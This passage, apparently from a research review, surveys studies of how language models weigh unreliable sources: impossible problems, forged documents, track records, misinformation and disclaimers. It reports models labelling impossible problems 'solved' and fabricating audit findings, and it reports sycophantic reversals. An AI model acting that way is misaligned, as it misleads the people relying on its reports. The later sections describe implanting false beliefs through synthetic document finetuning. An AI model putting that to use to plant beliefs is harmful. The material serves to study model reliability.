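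Yang and Wang (2026) included that control in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem yet Still Report It as Solved*. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a sound version and a version with a single change that made it impossible. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, but models could answer "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. All but one of the models rarely rejected a sound problem.

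Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 impossible problems between them. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still labelled the original "solved". Typically, the end of a beam had to lift off its support but a gauge reading showed it moving down, and the model set the reading aside. Unlike in Pradhan and Goley's chats, the model discounted the bad information and only the label was wrong. Software that reads only the label would miss the correction, though an engineer reading the reply would see it. Opus 4.8 made a worse mistake in five replies, where it stated the contradiction and then gave numbers for the impossible situation.

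Yang and Wang later let four models answer "flawed" and explain the defect. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9 in a fresh run without that option, but it solved only 19 of the sound ones, down from 24. Results from single runs need some caution, because with the original prompt Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs and only 12 in a fourth.

Models may be more likely to accept an invented premise if they can calculate with it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested four small open models on arithmetic problems with invented premises added. When one model was told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, it replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it was told instead that Jones sold each item for $3, it answered $42. The models flagged invented premises 8 to 30 percentage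 points less often when they could use them in the calculation. As Madiraju acknowledges, a user is entitled to say "suppose the price is $3", so accepting the premise isn't necessarily a mistake. Accepting a price from an unreliable document would be.

The task also affects how models respond to plain falsehoods. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), seven models generally objected less to a false statement when a user asked for reading material about it than when the user asked whether it was true. About 65% of the replies to requests for material contained some objection, and 29% mixed objection with agreement. Pradhan and Goley's models may have missed impossible statistics because nobody had asked whether the numbers were right.

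### Forgeries that models recognise

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models that read images as well as text. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a medical scan. If it answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a forged prescription with placeholder names and the wrong diagnosis. The models abandoned 80% of their correct answers.

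In 915 of the 3,232 conversations with a forged prescription, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence and kept the correct answer, but in 40% of those it later abandoned that answer. The rate was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 11% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. When the user claimed that specialists agreed, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 78% of its correct answers without the forged prescription and only 51% with it, perhaps because the document drew its attention back to the scan.

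These results partly reflect sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to users who disagree with them, because these models often gave in even when there was no document. The reply format may also explain some of the contradictions. A model had to write "Yes" or "No" before its reason, so the written reason couldn't influence the answer. In one reply, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" and then explained that the prescription was fictional and the scan clearly showed both kidneys.

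Ahmed and colleagues also tested something close to an open confession by stating in the model's instructions, in some conversations, that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect a real patient. With the specialist script, this cut Qwen3-VL-8B's reversals from 78% to 47% in conversations without a prescription, but only from 50.9% to 44.5% in conversations with one. Under another script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reversals rose from 89% to almost 100%. So the disclosure seems to have worked mainly for some reason other than discrediting the forgery. It may simply have indicated that this was a test.

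### Corrections and retractions

A text can also withdraw something it said earlier. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models short passages such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how likely each model was to continue with either day. In eight models, the withdrawn day kept some influence: the odds of Thursday over Monday were roughly 2 to 10 times higher than after a passage that mentioned Thursday in connection with a different event. A model can still answer "Monday" despite this influence if Monday was much more likely to begin with.

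*Lost with a Map* (2026) similarly found that an outdated source still influenced models four turns after an update, although this doesn't mean they went back to the old value. Both findings resemble the way information continues to influence people after it has been corrected.

Studies of retracted papers mostly test whether a model knows about the retraction, not whether it uses signs of fabrication in the text. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. The models said that the paper had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They also made only 55 false claims of retraction for 34,070 full articles. These results look more like a tendency to answer "no" than a judgement about the papers.

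Search tools can look up a retraction, but they often don't report it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to find the papers rather than vigilance, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about.

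None of these three studies compares a model's answers when it is given the same paper with and without a retraction notice, so none tests whether models use such notices in the text they are reading.

### Cues without a controlled test

The evidence on satire is thin. *WISE* (2025) describes reliable satire detection by language models as an open problem, though newer models may well have improved. Detecting satire also wouldn't show that a model keeps the satire's claims out of its answers. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, checks whether models repeat well-known joke answers to serious questions as fact. The satirical text isn't in the prompt, so this tests whether models absorbed the joke as fact during training.

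No study has directly tested whether models notice impossible affiliations, either. The closest evidence comes from questions about things that don't exist. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small on-device model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, while refusing fewer than 1% of ordinary questions. Comparable models did far better. But a model that corrects a question about a nonexistent university might still trust a paper whose author claims to work there.

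Apart from the ill-fitting methods in Pradhan and Goley's chats, tests of category errors also put the error in the question. *RefusalBench* (2025), for example, asks what colour sadness is and supplies a text which says that sadness is an emotion. With a hoax paper, the question is sound and the error is in the text.

Nobody seems to have compared how much models rely on a hoax paper with and without its written confession. Such a test would have to vary the length of the text, because models can miss a few odd words among many pages. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted absurd phrases in documents and asked a model to find them. Given a large batch, the model returned a neat table of invented findings with page numbers. It reported "disco dance" in a document that contained "volcano dance".

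## Do models weigh who is speaking?

Recent language models can nearly always identify which of two sources has the better record, yet some of them answer as if the record made no difference. Others misjudge the source, for example by assuming that a popular website is reliable. These faults need different remedies, because teaching a model more about sources would reduce misjudgement but wouldn't help a model that already judges correctly and doesn't use the result.

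### Britannica against an anonymous tract

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Each document imitated a particular kind of source, such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit, fan fiction or a rambling anonymous tract, and carried a label saying where it supposedly came from. Because the subjects were fictional, models couldn't already know the answers. Ahdritz and Kleiman mixed in irrelevant web pages, told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources, and set three tasks:

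1. Answer a factual question when only an unreliable document contains the answer. The correct reply is "I don't know."
2. Answer a question on which a reliable and an unreliable document disagree.
3. Write a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, leaving out whatever appears only in the unreliable one.

These are the error rates when the unreliable document was an anonymous tract and the reliable one came from Britannica:

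| Model | Tract alone | Tract against Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could correctly say which sources were better, and conclude that models don't consistently act on their own judgements. But the middle column shows that when Britannica was available, o3 gave its answer 98% of the time, so o3 could evidently act on a judgement about sources. It failed when acting on that judgement meant giving no answer. Similarly, three-year-olds can prefer the more accurate of two speakers and still keep believing a single adult who is always wrong.

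The summaries contain clearer cases of a model judging a source correctly but not acting on that judgement. In its plan for one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a piece of fan fiction was "not a factual source" and should count only if another document backed it up. None did, but the finished summary still named a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

Some errors came from too much caution. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged, and inserted a trivial disagreement into each pair, such as over the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini got 24% of these questions wrong, but it answered "I don't know" to 22%, so it can rarely have preferred the unreliable article. Its explanations typically described the Reuters article as more trustworthy, which would have settled the question, but it still declined to answer.

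### Knowing a record and using it

The SMeL Test's models date from mid-2025 or earlier. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, some much newer, on 500 invented scenarios. In the most useful comparison, two observers give conflicting reports. Trusted checks have confirmed seven of the first observer's eight earlier reports, but only four of the second's. Zhang and colleagues asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. Then they swapped the two records, changing nothing else, and measured how much the model's choices changed.

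| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

The scenarios don't establish which observer is right, so Zhang and colleagues don't call either choice correct, but one is still the better guess. If the observers are right 7/8 and 1/2 of the time, the odds that the first is right when they disagree are (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. When nothing else separates the reports, a reader who has to pick one should always choose the observer with the better record, which would give an effect of 100 points. A model that picked at random in proportion to those odds would show an effect of 75 points,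 close to Grok's. Grok may therefore have about the right degree of belief and express it inconsistently, but that can't explain an effect near zero.

GPT-5.4 did take into account where reports came from. Its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports traced back to separate original observations or to a single one. That is a sensible factor to use, but the model gave the observers' records very little weight by comparison. Qwen3.5-27B's choices are harder to justify, because they shifted by 44 points with the order in which the reports appeared.

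The neglect depends partly on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. When they listed the facts in a ledger and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the same in every scenario, the effect rose to about 65 points in both models. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B identified the better record 87% of the time, but the effect of swapping the records stayed below 1 point with every prompt.

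A model that ignores sources' track records in one task may use them in another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts by two men in a fictional village. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a new forecast was to be true when one man or the other endorsed it. If the models took the records at face value, their ratings would be about 90 and 50, a difference of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B, which had ignored the records in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, showed a difference of 41. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a difference of 38, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B showed less than half the expected difference, at 19 and 16. Qwen probably did so much better here because Guan's task was simpler, with one claim to rate at a time and no rival report.

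A good record at one task isn't necessarily a reason to trust someone at another. Guan also had the villagers explain local events, such as a recurring fever, by either natural causes (conditions in the goat pens) or spiritual ones (spirits of the burial ground). Five of the six models gave the forecaster's record weight when the explanation was natural, with differences of 18 to 30 points, but hardly any when it was spiritual, with differences of at most 6. DeepSeek-V3 gave the record as much weight on the causes of fevers as on the river. That seems too much, since predicting water levels well is weak evidence that someone understands disease.

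The models' reluctance about spirits is easier to justify, but disbelief in spirits explains only part of it. In another version, Guan had the models answer as people who had always lived in a village that believes in spirits. The spiritual claims then started at ratings of 26 to 63 instead of near zero, but in four of the five models the record still had less effect on spiritual claims than on claims about natural causes.

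The forecaster's account of his method also mattered. When he said a river spirit told him the levels, his record carried 5 to 18 points less weight on natural causes than when he said he read a marked post in the water. His record was 18 out of 20 in both cases, but a reader may reasonably think that a man who reads a marked post is more likely to be right about goat pens.

### How much should a dog's opinion count?

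In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" to four-option multiple-choice exam questions. They chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was correct, and put each question to three small open models hundreds of times.

Guo and colleagues measured the odds of the suggested option, which are its probability divided by the combined probability of all the others. On average, a hint from a given source multiplied those odds by roughly the same factor whether the model had initially thought the option likely or unlikely. For a dog, the average factor was about 11 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 8 in Gemma 4 E2B (converted from the logarithms in the paper). If Qwen had given an option a 25% chance, the dog's support would typically raise it to about 79%. A professor's support had more effect, with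 factors of 47 and 31, and a friend's had about as much as the dog's. The models were right to give the professor more weight than the dog, but a dog's opinion about an exam question should have a factor of 1, leaving the odds unchanged.

Another experiment rules out one defence of the models, that a person who reports what her dog thinks is hinting at what she thinks herself. Its prompt included a prediction, such as D, from an independent predictor. The prompt also gave the probability that the predictor was correct and specified that it otherwise chose evenly among the three wrong options.

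Call the predictor's accuracy *a*. If D is the right answer, the predictor names D with probability *a*. If B is right, the predictor makes a mistake with probability 1 − *a* and lands on D in a third of those cases, so it names D with probability (1 − *a*)/3. Its prediction therefore favours D over B by a factor of

*a* ÷ [(1 − *a*)/3] = 3*a*/(1 − *a*)

The same factor applies against A and C, so an ideal reader multiplies the odds of D by it. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is the logarithm of this expression, so the two agree. At an accuracy of 25% the factor is 1, because a predictor performing at chance provides no information. At 0% the factor is 0, and the reader should rule D out.

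| Stated accuracy | Ideal factor | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |

Qwen gave almost exactly the right weight to a predictor that was correct 95% of the time, but it also gave considerable weight to one that was correct 5% of the time. Gemma barely distinguished between the two predictors. Even when the prompt said the predictor was never correct, Gemma chose the option the predictor named 73% of the time and Qwen 79%, compared with 49% without a hint.

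A predictor that is always wrong is one of the few sources whose answer should be treated as evidence against that answer. Both models could move away from an option when the prompt directly said that someone rejected it. The line "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" divided the odds of X by about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But neither model worked out from an accuracy figure that it should move away from the predictor's answer. At around age four, children start to manage something similar with a speaker they have been told is a liar.

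Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". This still raised the odds of the suggested option, but only by a factor of about 1.6 in both models. In some replies, the model recognised a lie and picked another answer. In others, it mistook a report of what the actor believed for an order, which is a stranger mistake than trusting a liar. Gemma, for example, reasoned that it "must adhere to the instruction" and choose what the malicious actor believed.

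Warnings reduced the effect without removing it. When the hint appeared in a mock web page, a professor's support multiplied the odds that the model would give the suggested answer by 39 in Qwen and 37 in Gemma. When a added sentence told the model that the excerpt was untrusted and that it should not rely on the suggested answer, these factors fell to 5.6 and 7.8. The factor for the dog's support fell from 7.5 to 2.7 in Qwen and from 24 to 5.1 in Gemma. Nearly all the suggested answers in this test were wrong, so the models would have been more accurate if they had ignored the support entirely, which would bring the factor down to 1.

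Guo and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement during training could produce this behaviour. They trained a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. It learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative source more. The experiment shows that such a reward can have this effect, but the researchers could not check whether it did so in the models that trusted the dog, because they had no access to those models' training.

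These results may be weak evidence about larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested the same Qwen model, and it gave a valid reply to only 21% of their requests and never correctly named the better record. It may have been too weak to form a correct judgement, rather than forming one and ignoring it.

### Judging a source by its appearance

Outside experiments, sources rarely come with an accuracy figure, so readers have to judge them by cues such as format and reputation. Omar and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested 20 models on false medical claims in different kinds of text. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes (*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*). The study also used 140 examples of misinformation from social media and a set of clinical scenarios written for it. The basic prompt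 asked the model to identify anything medically wrong.

Models accepted the false claim in about 32% of cases. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the rate was almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit posts. According to Science-Based Medicine, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it accepted up to 64%.

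Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is true. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the discharge notes and Reddit posts mostly contained different claims. Science-Based Medicine says the claims were the same, but the other accounts describe separate collections. One discharge note, quoted in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, told patients with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk. The Reddit collection included a claim about rectal garlic. The cold milk advice is easier to believe in any format, and the models had probably been trained on text debunking popular health myths.

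Another part of the study keeps the claim constant and changes only who endorses it. Adding that a senior clinician considered the recommendation valid raised acceptance from 32% to 35%, while adding that it was popular lowered acceptance to about one in eight. The three-point rise is far smaller than the gap between the formats, which suggests that much of that gap came from the claims themselves. A stated endorsement isn't the same as a clinical style, though, so style may still have had its own effect. Settling the question would require swapping the claims between formats, with the cold milk claim in a Reddit post and the garlic claim in a discharge note.

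Trusting a discharge note more than a Reddit post is also reasonable. A doctor who read both would start with more confidence in the note, then notice that the advice about milk was bad. The models that accepted it may have weighed the source correctly but failed to check the content.

Models must also estimate the reliability of websites for themselves. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, Learn2Discern, which attributes altered answers to real news sites with external reliability ratings. Over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, the models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability did. Newer and larger models were better at moving toward claims that brought them closer to the truth,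 but no better at favouring reliable sites.

Misjudgement can't fully explain the models' preference for popular sites. A model that mistook popular sites for reliable ones would respond strongly to popularity, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the models responded only weakly to both popularity and reliability. The site seems to have had little influence on them at all. The 299 people whom Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed said they would trust a model less if it behaved this way.

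Models give more credence to a speaker who suits the subject, and in this they differ from people. An earlier study asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate the credibility of obscure, meaningless statements in New Age language. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.34 when the supposed author was a scientist and 3.69 when he was a spiritual guru. Guan repeated the test with the six models, each answering both as itself and in the role of particular participants. In ten of the twelve combinations, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist as more credible in ten of the twelve.

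The statements were meaningless, so the best response would have been to give either speaker little credit, though matching the speaker to the subject makes sense when statements mean something. When answering as themselves, two models gave the scientist's New Age statements the lowest possible rating every time, but they rated identical statements from the spiritual leader between 4 and 7.

### What does the speaker stand to gain?

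A competent source can still mislead a listener if it benefits from doing so. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first used a guessing game in which a player either received advice from another player or secretly saw that player's real answer. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further toward the secretly seen answer, which was not meant to influence them, than toward the advice. The other player also influenced them more when the two shared the reward than when they competed.

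In a second experiment, various people recommended financial products, homes or medical treatments. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and in what they stood to gain. Wu and colleagues compared the models' conclusions with a Bayesian model in which a speaker tries to maximise

λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener and recommends a product because it is good, so the recommendation is strong evidence. A speaker with λ = 0 and a large commission would recommend the product whatever its quality, and a listener who knows this should hardly change her mind.

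GPT-4o's conclusions correlated at 0.91 with the Bayesian model's and 0.94 with people's. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.94. Models that reason at length before answering matched the Bayesian model less closely, with correlations of 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's figure is an average of 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself and −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received one. It could evidently take account of motives when it received the recommendation itself, but failed to when advising a user, which is the role chatbots usually have.

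The Bayesian scores measure only whether a model applies its own judgements of the speaker, because Wu and colleagues calculated the ideal response from each model's ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. A model that trusted a swindler could score perfectly if its conclusions followed from that trust. The correlations with people are a better sign that GPT-4o and Claude also judged the speakers sensibly.

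The models did much worse on real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the products, the channels' trustworthiness and how much each channel benefited from the sponsorship. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the Bayesian model was at most 0.19 and sometimes about zero. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all twelve, but to at most 0.31.

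Some of this drop probably comes from the material. Every channel had a sponsor, so incentives varied less than in the second experiment, which tends to lower correlations. The transcripts also contain claims about the product that can reasonably affect its rating. But neither point explains why a one-sentence reminder helped. The models apparently knew that a sponsor was paying the speaker and used that fact more once the prompt mentioned it. They also followed the Bayesian model less closely when the transcripts were long, so they may give too little weight to a funding statement on the last page of a paper.

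## What do models learn from training documents that declare themselves false?

A model trained on thousands of documents that open with a disclaimer that they are false usually still comes to believe what they claim, provided the claim is plausible. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how deeply researchers can implant false beliefs in a language model. Safety researchers want to implant such beliefs for experiments, such as seeing how a model behaves when it wrongly believes nobody is testing it.

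### Implanting a false fact

The method, synthetic document finetuning, starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, including invented evidence. One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises thousands of them.

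For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a short tag at the start of each generated document and excluded it from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the finetuned models kept bringing up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations.

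They did this for 24 false facts, which they sorted into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Events after its training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports that say otherwise |
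| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough chemistry to find the claim doubtful on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

### Does the model believe it?

A finetuned model that repeats a sentence may have learned only that sentence. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave their models tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned in the question. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers that didn't clearly fit either.

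They also challenged the implanted beliefs by telling the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking them to find the errors in a text that made the false claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the beliefs survived, though the egregiously false ones were fragile. A model that had only read the claim in its prompt used it about as readily as a finetuned model in the indirect tasks, but often gave it up when challenged.

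Reasoning before answering made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and it switched between the implanted fact and the true one during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one reply about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Finally, they looked inside the models with probes, the simple classifiers that Pradhan and Goley also used. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to tell false from true across subjects. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data and three of the five about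 earlier events. Catching a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up on words of surprise, which were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web pages.

"Belief" is a loose word for what these models learn. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some earlier experiments with the method, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may be playing a role, or may hold an implanted belief only in some contexts. For example, the gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Still, these tests measure absorption fairly well.

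### Warnings at the top of the page

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues report a test in which they began every generated document with a disclaimer that it was synthetic and had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In a longer version, they also summarized the invented world and pointed out which parts of it were false. Both versions weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the other grades of facts.

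To check whether the models had overlooked the warning, Slocum and colleagues made it more conspicuous, with wording such as "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", and got the same result. They also replaced the documents with generated conversations between a user and an assistant, and put the warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message, but again only for egregious facts.

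The models understood the warnings. When Slocum and colleagues asked them whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and said the documents were false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama model rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet it still absorbed their claims. After finetuning, it rated documents on its implanted subject as more realistic than before, and for some plausible facts as more realistic than actual web pages. Training on an unreliable source can therefore also make a model worse at recognising that the source is unreliable.

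The results for the most plausible facts deserve less weight than the rest. The original Llama model already tended to accept the false claims about events after its training data, because the true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. Belief in these claims therefore had little room to fall, with or without a disclaimer. The subtle claims and the earlier events are better evidence, since the original model had some basis for rejecting them.

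General knowledge of the method didn't protect the models either. Before implanting the facts, Slocum and colleagues trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning. These models believed the facts as much as the others did.

### When the model was told to pretend

One version did prevent a model from absorbing the false claims. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on conversations that began with a system prompt (the developer's instructions to a chatbot). The prompt described the false world, said it was false, and told the model to "pretend as if these facts are true". When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer showed the implanted beliefs. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of documents instead of conversations prevented belief only in the egregious facts and weakened belief in some of the others.

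Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary, truthful behaviour alone. Alternatively, because the system prompt described the false world in full, the model may have taken its answers from the prompt and stored less of the false world in its weights. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false world and barely reduced belief. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to finetune a model on conversations that supply the whole false world, call it false and give no instruction to pretend.

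### Institutions and writing style

Osmanovic Thunström expected models to rank academic sources highly. Slocum and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having Claude rewrite their documents into three sets. One set attributed the claims to well-known real people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and the third mentioned no people or institutions. The three sets implanted the facts equally well.

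Replacing technical terms with plain language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, especially one that made the model choose between two detailed technical descriptions of the world. This may have nothing to do with authority, because the rewriting also made the documents more generic and gave the model less practice with the test's vocabulary. The invented institutions were all believable, so the result for institutions doesn't show what a model would learn from a paper that acknowledges an obviously fictional one, such as Starfleet Academy.

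Style seems to matter more when training texts disagree. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, finetuned Llama 2 7B, an older and much smaller model, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two contradictory biographies in different styles, for example a newspaper's and a novel's, with five wordings of each. The finetuned model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 61% for newspapers over social media posts and 60% for correct spelling over bad spelling. The model still favoured newspapers over novels when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so it wasn't simply favouring whatever resembled the test.

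Li and colleagues propose that a model learns during its original training which features go with text that agrees with the rest of the data, and then gives text with those features more weight. The preference is still modest, at 64 to 36. All 40,000 documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments agreed with each other, so a preference of that size could make little difference there.

### Why a disclaimer may not stop absorption

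Part of the explanation follows directly from how training works. Let *D* be the disclaimer and *x*₁, *x*₂, … the tokens of the document after it. The training program reduces

−log *p*(*x*₁ | *D*) − log *p*(*x*₂ | *D*, *x*₁) − …

Each term is the loss for one token, given everything before it. The model can use the disclaimer as context in every term. A reader who is told that a page is false can decline to learn from it, but the model is still trained to predict every token. If a document says that cakes bake at 450°F, training makes "450" more probable there, whatever the first line says.

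This shows only that the model will get better at predicting the claim after a disclaimer. The explanation for why the claim also becomes more probable without one is conjecture. The same weights produce the model's predictions in both situations, so an adjustment made in one will tend to carry over to the other. The finetuning data counteracts this only if some of the texts without a disclaimer give the true temperature.

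In a toy model of how this might work, the log-odds of "450" over "350" are *a* in ordinary text and *a* + *b* after a disclaimer, with *b* starting at zero. If every document about cakes carries the disclaimer, each training step raises *a* and *b* by the same amount, because the loss depends only on their sum. Suppose training raises the claim's probability after a disclaimer from 0.01 to 0.95, which takes the log-odds from −4.6 to 2.9. Half of that increase goes to *a*, which ends at about −0.8, a probability of 0.30 in text with no disclaimer.

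| Probability of the claim before training | After training, with the disclaimer | After training, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

In the toy model, documents with no disclaimer would raise *a* alone, and all three claims would end at 0.95. So the disclaimer nearly blocks the absurd claim but only modestly weakens the plausible one, which is roughly what Slocum and colleagues found. The toy model predicts a larger effect on the plausible claim than they observed, though, so if the account is right at all, training must change *a* more than *b* in a real model. Nobody has tested this by examining a model's internals.

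Under this account, the position of the warning also matters. Slocum and colleagues put their disclaimers at the top, the best possible position, because there they could affect every later prediction. The confession in the first bixonimania preprint was in the Results section, so it could affect only the predictions after that point.

### Could a model learn "these documents say so"?

In principle, a model could raise only *b*. It would predict the documents just as well and still recommend 350°F to everyone else. It would have learned which claims about cakes appear in a certain kind of document without learning anything false about cakes.

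The two outcomes have the same loss on documents that all carry the disclaimer, so only other training data can favor one over the other. If the training set also contained ordinary recipes at 350°F, any rise in *a* would make those recipes harder to predict, so *b* would have to account for the documents with the disclaimer. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 web pages probably contained very few such counterexamples to any given claim, but a great deal of text that never mentioned the implanted subject. That would explain why the tag and the web pages together taught the models not to raise the subject unprompted, but hardly reduced their belief when someone asked about it.

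*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence that contrasting examples can keep a belief conditional. Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on generated documents about roughly a thousand facts, mostly false, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They also trained it on the original model's answers to ordinary requests that had no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag. With this mixture and small training steps, the model believed a false fact when it was in the tag, and no more than the original model did when it wasn't. With larger steps, the belief appeared without the tag too. When they trained on the documents alone, the rate of belief without the tag was 0.56 even with the smallest steps.

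So a model's beliefs can depend on context, but achieving this required extra examples and careful tuning. The tag contained the fact but, unlike a disclaimer, didn't indicate whether it was true. Teaching a model that a tag marks unreliable text would be a further step.

### Why do models still know that Hogwarts is fictional?

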